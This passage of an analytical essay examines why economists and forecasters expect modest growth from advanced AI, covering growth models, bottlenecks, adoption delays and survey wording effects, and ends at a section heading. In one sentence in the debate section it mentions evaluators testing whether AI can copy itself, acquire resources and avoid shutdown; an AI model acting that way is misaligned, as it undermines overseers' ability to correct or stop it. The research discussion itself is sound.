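Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the FRI study, was shocked by how little change the others expected. He described his disagreement in a post on his blog, Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). He had no record of his answers to the FRI survey, so he reported those he gave to equivalent questions in LEAP, the monthly expert panel, in early February 2026. There he gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and the slow one 3%. No other superforecaster in the FRI study thought rapid progress so likely.

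McCluskey forecast that the US economy would grow by 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make it about 260 times larger. His 10th percentile was 11% and his 90th was 85%. Even the 11% is above the median economist's 90th percentile of 7% for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario. He reasons that population growth drives economic growth, and that AI with human abilities amounts to a very fast-growing population. Growth would then depend on something like how quickly factories can build robots, and he thinks manufacturing can expand by well over 20% a year.

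He offers several hypotheses about why the others disagreed:

- They may assume that AI progress halts soon after 2030, "just in time to prevent them from needing to make unusual predictions" about later decades.
- Economists may imagine a future in which people already have nearly everything they want, so that there is little demand for more production.
- The AI company employees who took the survey may have been those who saw the least impact from AI, since the others were too busy.
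- Forecasters may rely too heavily on the most salient historical growth rates.

The first and last of these reasons are versions of the expectation that normal life continues. Belief in human uniqueness isn't on the list, although McCluskey comes close to it when he says he saw no sign that others had thought of AI as an addition to the population. He also suspects that most participants didn't consider how AI would change its own adoption, for instance by making it easy to start companies staffed mostly by AIs.

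The published explanations support some of McCluskey's hypotheses better than others. The economist who forecast 3.5% expected AI's capabilities to level off at some point, but not everyone assumed a halt. Another economist expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 whatever happened before 2030. Forecasters also cited demand, though usually not in the way McCluskey suggests. One economist worried that growing inequality would leave too few people able to buy what AI produced, rather than too few wanting it. Selection may have affected the AI company sample, but it can't easily explain the low forecasts of superforecasters, most of whom accepted the invitation. Reliance on past growth has the best support, at least for superforecasters, who named it as their leading reason.

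McCluskey is wrong that nobody else thought about the supply of labour. The superforecaster who multiplied the post-war growth rate wrote that the cost of manpower had limited growth in that period, and that automation would ease the limit. This forecaster had much the same model as McCluskey but reached about a third of his growth rate, because the forecaster asked how much to scale up past growth, while McCluskey asked how fast robots could multiply.

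McCluskey is also an outlier explaining why everyone else went wrong, and he admits he is still confused about the size of the disagreement. An economist could equally ask why he gives so little weight to the lack of any precedent for 32% growth. He would appeal to a different reference class, the large accelerations in past growth. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of long-term growth as a series of modes, each much faster than the last.

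### What eight weeks of argument changed

If forecasters' reasons determine their forecasts, good counterarguments should change those forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, though with forecasts about catastrophe rather than economic growth. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the test as an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mainly safety researchers and researchers with wide knowledge of AI. They considered whether AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, by 2100.

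The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online. Every two weeks, each held a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Together they looked for "cruxes", events whose outcomes would probably be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk.

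The median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, and that news about near-term GDP growth would close almost none of it.

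Other attempts at persuasion had similar results. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament did not materially change the views of specialists or superforecasters. Such stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and about 41% gave a more complicated answer.

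Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, because both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues ask how much such beliefs come from explicit argument, and how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words or from motives unrelated to the truth. However, a person can understand an argument perfectly and still find it weak. The study also had only 22 participants, and the team had chosen people who disagreed strongly.

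The two groups started from different assumptions about change. The sceptics were "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly", which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations. Someone who thinks like the sceptics would probably not be persuaded by an economic model that predicts 30% annual growth, however carefully it was argued.

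Doubts about AI's eventual abilities explain little of this disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Some sceptics added that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people, which is a version of the human-uniqueness explanation. The two groups differed far more on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

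## Whether economic models justify the low numbers

People who expect little growth from very capable AI may understand the economics better than those who expect a lot. If a standard economic model in which AI surpasses people at most tasks can produce growth of 3.5% a year, we don't need psychology to explain the forecast. Results from published models range from almost no effect to explosive growth, and much of that range comes from different assumptions about the work AI leaves to people.

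### Calculations that assume limited AI

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem: when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving on them. He filled in the numbers from other people's studies:

1. One team had asked GPT-4 how far AI could help with each of 19,265 work tasks. Weighting occupations by their total wages, Acemoglu counts 20% of the economy's tasks as exposed to AI.
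2. A study of computer vision found that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.
3. In two experiments, on office writing and customer service, AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of exposed work, so the overall saving is 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in TFP of 0.66% after ten years, or about 0.064 percentage points a year.

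An earlier draft gave 0.71%, the figure AI Frontiers still quotes. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high because AI will save less on tasks that are harder for it to learn. His adjusted figure is 0.53%.

Acemoglu's arithmetic is correct, but his inputs describe the AI of 2023. People in the writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5. The 23% figure applies to computer vision, and Acemoglu warns that extending it to other AI is "not an innocuous step". He also leaves out the possibility that AI will change how scientists work, because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years.

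Several other low estimates share these inputs, so they add less support than independent estimates would. According to Cunningham's list of forecasts, studies from the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model reuse the 23%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD working paper, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points.

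Acemoglu's formula gives a much larger estimate for AI like that in the FRI study's rapid scenario. If, for illustration, AI were profitable in 60% of work and halved the cost of that work, productivity would rise by 30%, or about 2.7% a year for ten years. This is only a rough estimate, because Hulten's theorem is most accurate for small changes.

The FRI economists' forecast is harder to justify when compared with Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast. Karger and colleagues note that official and private forecasters typically expect long-run US growth of 1.7%, so the economists' 3.5% for the rapid scenario adds 1.8 points. Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI would add about 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for a decade, assuming AI that could handle only moderately difficult tasks and no outdoor or physical labour. The economists added only slightly more, though they were told to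 imagine AI that can run a company and do plumbing. The periods differ, and the largest gains might be over by the late 2040s, but the economists' forecast seems to include little extra growth from the much stronger AI.

### How replacing workers could make growth explode

Machines and workers currently need each other. A firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output, so lasting growth depends on making workers more productive, which rich countries have managed at about 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what economic theory predicts if machines can take the workers' place. In the simplest case, output is

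Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces. Machines can now build more machines, and the economy can keep growing without any more people. A is in effect the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year.

The speed depends on A. The growth rate of the stock of machines is the share of output invested times A, minus the share of machines that wear out each year. In the United States, about 20% of output is invested and 5% of machines wear out each year. At those rates, if $100 of machinery produces $40 a year, roughly what it produces today with workers' help, growth is only 3%. To reach 30%, the same machinery would have to produce $175 a year. A society that invested half its output could reach 15% with machinery that produces $40.

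So a forecaster can accept that machines will replace workers and still expect ordinary growth if the machines stay expensive, which the FRI study's scenarios allow. But if A keeps rising, growth speeds up every year, and there would be strong incentives to improve machines that do the work.

Research could provide those improvements, though ideas seem to get harder to find. With the values that the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use, each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times the research effort. Human research effort can't outgrow the population for long, but if AI does the research, extra output can pay for more AI researchers, who raise output again. Growth explodes if this loop runs faster than ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone may not be enough, but that automating production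 would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions.

Korinek and Suh get their 18% growth by assuming that AI automates tasks in order of how much computing power they need, from least to most, and automates all of them within 20 years. Acemoglu reports that GDP doubles over the first ten years of this scenario, an average of about 7% a year, so the fastest growth must come later. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, and AI never automates all of them.

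In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the added output pays for more investment. According to Cunningham's summary, the default settings give world growth of 30% a year by 2035, and growth could exceed 20% with only 30% of useful tasks automated. The model's hypothetical planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, far more than anyone did. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

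### Bottlenecks

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that the two camps disagree largely because economists take bottlenecks seriously. Computing is the standard example. Jones points out that a desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s (cited in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to do everything the computer can't.

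Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. If machines do a share s of the economy's tasks, by value, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can use more of what has become cheap in place of what is still scarce. At σ = 1, unlimited output of one task would make GDP unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, making software free would raise GDP by less than 1%, since software is now about 2% of GDP. Making cognitive labour free, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 19%.

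A 19% gain from 2030 to 2050 is about 0.9 points of growth a year, almost exactly what the FRI economists add for the rapid scenario. A respectable model can therefore produce their number, but it assumes that AI takes over all cognitive work and no physical work, and that everyone who did the cognitive work is left idle. If the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs and were equally productive there, with the stock of machinery unchanged, the same model would give a gain of about 48%, or 2 points a year.

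A simpler example shows why it matters whether workers move to other tasks. Suppose tasks can't substitute for one another, so making each product takes a fixed amount of every task, and workers freed from some tasks move to those that remain. If machines take over a share s of the work at no cost, each unit of output needs only 1 − s as much human work as before, so the same workforce can produce 1/(1 − s) times as much. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* gives the same upper limit, drawing on a model by the economist Benjamin Jones.

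| Share of work that no longer needs people (illustration) | Output multiplied by | Growth added per year if the change takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 points |
| 80% | 5 | 8.4 points |
| 90% | 10 | 12.2 points |
| 99% | 100 | 25.9 points |

The FRI economists' forecasts imply that the economy of 2050 would be a quarter larger in the rapid scenario than in their unconditional forecast. In this illustration, output would rise by that much if AI replaced people in a further 20% of work. Yet in the scenario AI surpasses people at most tasks. Replacing people in half of all work would double output, and replacing them in 90% would multiply it by ten.

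The illustration leaves out several limits on output. People who move to new jobs need time to retrain, and they need buildings and equipment, so output would rise by less if capital didn't grow too. Demand may not rise in the same proportions, since few people want ten times as many meals or haircuts, and some people would rather work less. The illustration also leaves out gains in output from AI making the remaining workers more productive or speeding up research. These omissions could explain a gap between 25% and 100%, but reducing a tenfold increase to 25% would require a lot of delay or missing capital.

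Bottlenecks have their largest effect in the long run. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always have to do 5% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can do everything, growth explodes, but only when the last few bottlenecks disappear. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks.

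Before then, growth can still be fast. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built bottlenecks into the Anthropic Institute's model, with σ at 0.5. Even their scenario with 15% growth includes no robots. In that scenario, AI can be used for half of the economy's tasks by 2030 and firms use it for 60% of that work, so AI affects 30% of tasks and more than doubles productivity on them. GDP is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI, or 21% higher if capital is harder to expand. They attach no probability to the scenario, and 15% growth might not last. But it shows that an economist can't conclude from bottlenecks alone that growth will stay near 3%, because growth also depends on how much work AI takes over and how quickly.

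Their survey of 10,980 American adults comes close to testing whether low growth forecasts follow from people's own beliefs about AI. Respondents said what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model, and the median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030. In the FRI study, the public forecast growth of 3.0% for the late 2040s. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation, and the two surveys asked different people about different years. Still, the gap suggests that people's beliefs about AI's abilities, use and time savings may imply faster growth than they would predict if asked for a growth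 rate.

Other modellers reach higher numbers without denying that bottlenecks exist. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a recent model in which growth can become explosive if automation advances fast enough. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who predicted 32% growth, found much of a talk by Jones sensible but thinks automation will come sooner. So in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), he expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

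### Resources, regulation and what GDP misses

A shortage of energy or materials would limit growth even if machines did all the work. Trammell and Korinek doubt that the economy will reach such a limit soon. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, a share that isn't clearly rising, and sunlight delivers energy to Earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

They also work out long-run growth if natural resources keep a 5% share of income. It equals TFP growth divided by the share of income that goes to inputs people can't accumulate. Today that is mainly labour, at about two-thirds of income, so 1% TFP growth gives 1.5% growth. If machines replaced workers, only natural resources would be left, and the same 1% would give 20%. This result describes the distant future, and it fails if machines need resources in fixed amounts. For the 2040s, the speed at which people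 can build power stations, mines and chip factories matters more, and the long-run theory is little help in estimating it. An economist who expects construction to be slow has a reason for caution that doesn't depend on believing in human uniqueness or assuming that normal life will continue.

Regulation can slow the adoption of AI even where the technology works well. AI Frontiers gives the example of medical imaging, where hospitals that want to use AI must deal with device rules, malpractice liability, insurers' payment codes and state licensing boards. The IMF study on Cunningham's list estimates that regulation could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30%. A cut of the same proportion would lower 18% growth only to about 12%.

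Sectors that are hard to automate also become a larger part of the economy, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. When factories and software firms get more productive, they can pay more, so hospitals and schools have to raise wages too, even if a nurse sees no more patients. Care becomes more expensive relative to other things and takes up more of total spending. Health care is already about 18% of US GDP. As AI gets better at other work, the growth rate therefore depends more on the sectors it has barely affected.

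GDP also doesn't capture some of AI's possible benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that decades of additional healthy life could matter more to people than faster growth. Korinek and colleagues leave out AI's effects on households, most of which GDP doesn't count. GDP can overstate the benefits too, as in a case Acemoglu describes where manipulative uses of AI raise GDP by 2% while making people worse off.

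Economists might therefore forecast low growth and still expect AI to transform people's lives. The FRI economists don't seem to have meant this, since they expected Americans in the rapid scenario to rate their lives slightly lower in 2050 than in 2024.

### The case for slow adoption

The FRI economists most often cited slow adoption as their reason for expecting AI to add so little to growth. Verschuere and Cameron, writing in the online magazine ProMarket, think estimates of AI's effects differ so much partly because economic modellers concentrate on what AI can do and neglect how fast it spreads. Electricity could power factories in 1882, and computers could simplify many tasks in the 1950s, but decades passed before either showed up in productivity statistics. Firms have now given workers AI tools, but Verschuere and Cameron say most haven't yet reorganised to benefit from them.

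The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and people's adoption of those products, and argue that adoption can't happen faster than people, organisations and institutions can change. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of human work. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, calls people who expect AI to change work over several decades "the patient".

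Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan developed the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Because someone can hold most of this view without doubting the rapid scenario, it is the most serious alternative to a psychological explanation.

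However, a delay only postpones growth. AI Frontiers estimates that electrification took 40 years and computerisation 20. If AI reached the level of the rapid scenario in 2030 and spread as computers did, it would still be spreading in the late 2040s, when the FRI economists expect 3.5% growth. If it spread as electricity did, the main gains could come after 2050. An economist who uses delay to explain the low forecasts therefore has to think that AI will spread more like electricity than like computers, or that the fastest growth will come in the 2030s and end by 2045.

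Capable AI might also shorten the delay, as McCluskey argues, by making it easy to found new firms, which have no old habits to change. In existing firms it might plan the reorganisation, write the software and prepare applications to regulators, so a shortage of people with these skills shouldn't hold firms back for decades. New firms would still need licences, electricity, premises and customers who trust them, and they would face opposition from workers and businesses with something to lose. All these causes contributed to the historical delay, and the scenario removes only some of them. Nobody has measured how much of the 40 years each one explains, so economists can reasonably disagree about how much of the delay would remain.

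### Where the two explanations enter the models

A belief in human uniqueness can enter a model as a list of tasks that machines never take over. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for at least several decades people will probably keep doing tasks such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The rapid scenario contradicts part of this list, since its robots can do plumbing in any home. Jones and Tonetti say that past data can't determine what share of tasks machines will never do, and they try several values.

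Verschuere and Cameron set firmer limits. They estimate that AI can automate at most 12% of construction work, about 68% of work in information, technology and finance, and 75% of customer service. They say better models won't raise these limits because the remaining work is physical, regulated or based on relationships. For example, they say AI cannot automate a radiologist's final diagnosis. The limits therefore depend on predictions about people and law as well as technology, and they largely determine the results: about $2 trillion of extra US output in the long run and 20 million lost jobs. Verschuere and Cameron work for a commodity trading firm that says it could profit if AI-related assets rise.

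A different premise is that people will keep wanting services from humans. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after engines replaced them for most purposes. Korinek expects people to go on paying for human childcare, sport, art and religious services. But on its own, this preference is a poor explanation for growth of 3.5%, because it would have to be very strong. If the output of automated goods grows by 18% a year and the output of human services doesn't grow at all, measured growth is 18% multiplied by the share of spending that goes to automated goods. For growth to be only 3.5%, people would have to spend about 80% of their money on human services. All the wages in today's economy add up to only about 60% of income.

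The expectation that normal life will continue enters economic models through the choice of which part of the past to extrapolate from. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Jones and Tonetti explain this steady growth by arguing that automation was already behind most of it. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their total factor productivity growth since then. On this view, revolutionary technologies have to keep arriving for growth to stay at its usual rate, and AI may be the next one.

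In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends heavily on how much faster machines are assumed to improve than people. If the gap matches the historical one across private business, 3.6 points a year, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. The historical estimates are shaky because they rely on ChatGPT's answers about how many tasks firms automated each year. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The same equations can therefore support a forecast that 2050 will look familiar or one that it will be unrecognisable. Choosing between them requires judging whether AI that surpasses people at most tasks is more like the average machine since 1950 or more like the computer.

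## How the wording of a question moves the answer

Karger and colleagues cite 2047 as AI researchers' median estimate of when AI will outperform people at all tasks. In the same survey, researchers who were asked when machines could take over every occupation gave 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so if wording can move a forecast by 69 years, it might also explain some of the low forecasts of economic growth.

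### Every task or every occupation

Both dates come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They surveyed 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, who had all recently published at leading AI venues. In 2023 they randomly assigned respondents to questions; 1,714 answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations.

The first group had to say when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second group had to say when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do them "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both groups were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

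Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reaches a 50% chance, and includes results from a similar 2016 survey.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates are now mostly of historical interest, but the gap has appeared in all three surveys. The date for occupations is later than the date for tasks, when it should be the same or earlier. Jobs consist of tasks, and fitting those tasks together is another task, so machines that could do every task could do every job.

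Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same gap between tasks and occupations in the raw answers from 2023, so averaging didn't create it. Among respondents asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years away for machines being able to do every task and 70 years away for every occupation. Among those asked for probabilities by fixed dates, the median answer was a 30% chance that machines could do every task within 20 years, but only a 2% chance for every occupation.

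Researchers may think a job contains something beyond its tasks, such as responsibility or judgement, which would be a belief in human uniqueness. If so, few of them think it will prevent jobs from being automated forever. Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years, so fewer than 1% of the people asked to name a year can have answered "never".

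The word "occupation" also doesn't produce late dates by itself. Before the question about all occupations, the same group answered questions about four particular ones, including retail sales. Those asked for probabilities gave a median 90% chance that machines could fully take over retail sales by 2073, but a median 10% chance for all occupations by that year. If researchers had mainly been thinking of customers who want to deal with a person, they should have put retail sales among the last jobs to be automated.

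When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science, health care, management and the arts. Neither teaching nor personal care was in the top five. This fits better with a belief that some abilities are very hard to automate than with a belief that people will always want human company. But AI researchers know the difficulties of computing and science better than those of nursing, and it may be reasonable to expect that the people who build AI systems will be among the last to be replaced by them.

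The gap is also consistent with respondents expecting working life to change slowly. "Task" may suggest a short exercise of the kind researchers use to test AI, while "full automation of labor", a phrase in the second question, suggests a society without jobs. In the preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suspect that some people answered about the adoption of AI despite the instruction not to. Another result supports the idea that something other than technology lengthened the forecasts for occupations. Researchers estimated how far AI had advanced towards human-level performance in their own field since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, AI would reach that level in a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for tasks and far from the 93 for occupations.

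Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and they caution that the questions differed in other ways. People in the occupation group had just named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated when machines could do it. Thinking of a hard case first could easily have pushed their next answer later, and people in the task group might also have given later dates if they had first named the hardest task. If so, the later date would reflect more careful thought rather than a special belief about jobs. Some respondents may also have assumed that occupations include physical work and tasks don't.

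Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this difference can't explain much of the gap. Even a disruption that stopped automation completely would need a 93% chance of happening within 20 years to reduce the probability from 30% to 2%.

This effect could matter for growth forecasts. An economist who expects machines to be able to do all tasks by 2047 has much more reason to predict unusual growth in the late 2040s than one who expects them to take over all occupations by 2116. Adamczewski finds that people have reported the task date far more widely, so the usual picture of what AI researchers expect is the more dramatic of the two. He combines the questions into a single forecast, which gives a 50% chance by 2073.

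In the FRI study's rapid scenario, respondents had to assume that AI had the listed abilities, so believing those abilities would arrive later shouldn't have affected their conditional forecasts. But someone who accepted every listed ability could still have pictured today's occupations surviving and forecast growth on that basis. The survey of AI researchers makes this plausible but doesn't show that any economist did it.

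### The same risk as a percentage and as odds

Wording has a far larger effect on answers about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute described this effect in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), its report on a 2022 forecasting tournament. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

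The institute then went back to the same people, gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". This time the median estimate was 1 in 15 million for the chance of extinction and 1 in 30 million for the chance of extinction caused by AI. The estimate for extinction from any cause had fallen by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000.

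The format and the examples had both changed, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They seem to have believed that extinction was very unlikely without having a particular probability in mind. Someone answering in whole percentages can't put "very unlikely" below 1%, but a list of freak accidents makes 1 in a million look like a normal answer.

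People can hold such beliefs firmly even when the number they give depends heavily on the format of the question. In the institute's later debate between sceptics and people worried about AI, eight weeks of argument barely moved either side. But the debaters were not the people who had been tested on the format, and when Karger gave the interview the institute hadn't tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with small probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, which is the opposite of what we would expect if practice with rare events pushed estimates down. However, those researchers may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried about AI.

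This enormous effect of wording on extinction estimates makes little difference to median growth forecasts. A 5% chance of extinction puts the overall median at about the 47th percentile of the outcomes in which people survive, and a 1 in 15 million chance puts it at the 50th. That difference would hardly change the forecast growth rate.

The same vagueness about small probabilities would matter more for an average. Suppose an economist expects 2.5% growth but thinks a boom with 30% growth is "very unlikely". If that means a 5% chance, the boom adds about 1.4 percentage points to average expected growth, but if it means 1 in 15 million, the boom adds almost nothing. This is a reason for anyone using these surveys to plan for explosive growth to be wary of the exact probabilities that respondents, particularly members of the public, give it.

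### A share of experts reported as a probability

The people who write a survey can easily misread its results, as happened in the first report from LEAP, the monthly expert panel. In that report, published in November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore the share of panelists the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario, not the probability that it would occur.

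Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard compared it to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), works through the difference. With figures adapted from that post, suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% will choose it by mistake. The expected share is then

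(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36

So the forecaster should answer 36%, despite giving rapid progress only a 23% chance, because the institute scored forecasts by their squared error. If it had scored them by absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and some probably gave their own probability instead. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading the question. The published figure may therefore mix answers to different questions, and no one can separate them now.

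The institute corrected the report in early December 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. In the institute's defence, a prediction about a vote can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. Karger also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings. As a solution, titotal proposes asking for both a direct probability and a prediction that the institute can score.

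The error doesn't help explain low growth forecasts. In the FRI study, respondents gave the probability that a panel would choose each scenario, so they didn't have to predict shares. They still had to allow for the panel being wrong, but errors in these probabilities would matter little because economists forecast similar growth in every scenario. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise their weighted forecast for the late 2040s by only 0.15 percentage points. Their forecasts under the rapid scenario don't depend on its probability.

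Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario described too much progress, which could lead respondents to expect more from AI than they otherwise would. That should have raised their growth forecasts, so it can't explain why the forecasts are low. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000, while other people told the institute that AI already had them. Respondents who read the same description may therefore be imagining very different AI systems.

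### Wording and growth itself

None of these experiments varied the wording of a question about economic growth. The closest parallel is another comparison in the surveys of AI researchers. The FRI study gave a probability and asked for the matching growth rate, but a survey can also give a growth rate and ask how likely it is. Grace and colleagues asked both kinds of question about dates. In 2023, people asked for the year with an even chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, describes effects of this kind in all its forecasting questions.

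Since the two formats are logically equivalent, the difference is a rough measure of how far format alone can move a forecast, not of what people believe about AI or jobs. If growth forecasts were equally sensitive, the economists' 3.5% for the rapid scenario might have been 7% in another format. Growth of 7% would make living standards far higher by 2050, but it is still well below the 18% in Korinek's model.

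Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) ran a more general test in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. Their 1,147 participants forecast quantities on various topics and answered some questions twice, once with probabilities and once with quantiles. One of the LEAP report's authors replied to Bouchard that the panel would include its own tests of framing.

Researchers could easily test how wording affects growth forecasts by describing the same very capable AI to everyone but showing past growth rates to only half of them. If the people who didn't see the rates gave higher forecasts, showing the rates would be partly responsible for the low numbers, though economists might not react because they know recent growth rates by heart. Researchers could also ask some people what share of all work machines would do, and others which occupations would remain, before asking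 both groups about growth. A lower forecast from the second group would show that thinking about jobs lowers growth forecasts. In a third test, researchers could ask how many times larger the economy will be in 2050 instead of how fast it will grow, since people may misjudge how growth compounds.

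## Psychological evidence for a belief in human uniqueness

Psychologists have often measured how sharply people separate humans from machines, but have rarely asked the same people to forecast anything. Their experiments show how common a belief in human uniqueness is and what strengthens or weakens it, but not whether it lowers anyone's growth forecast. The closest evidence on that question comes from the FRI study's forecasts of which jobs will last.

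### How people react to more capable AI

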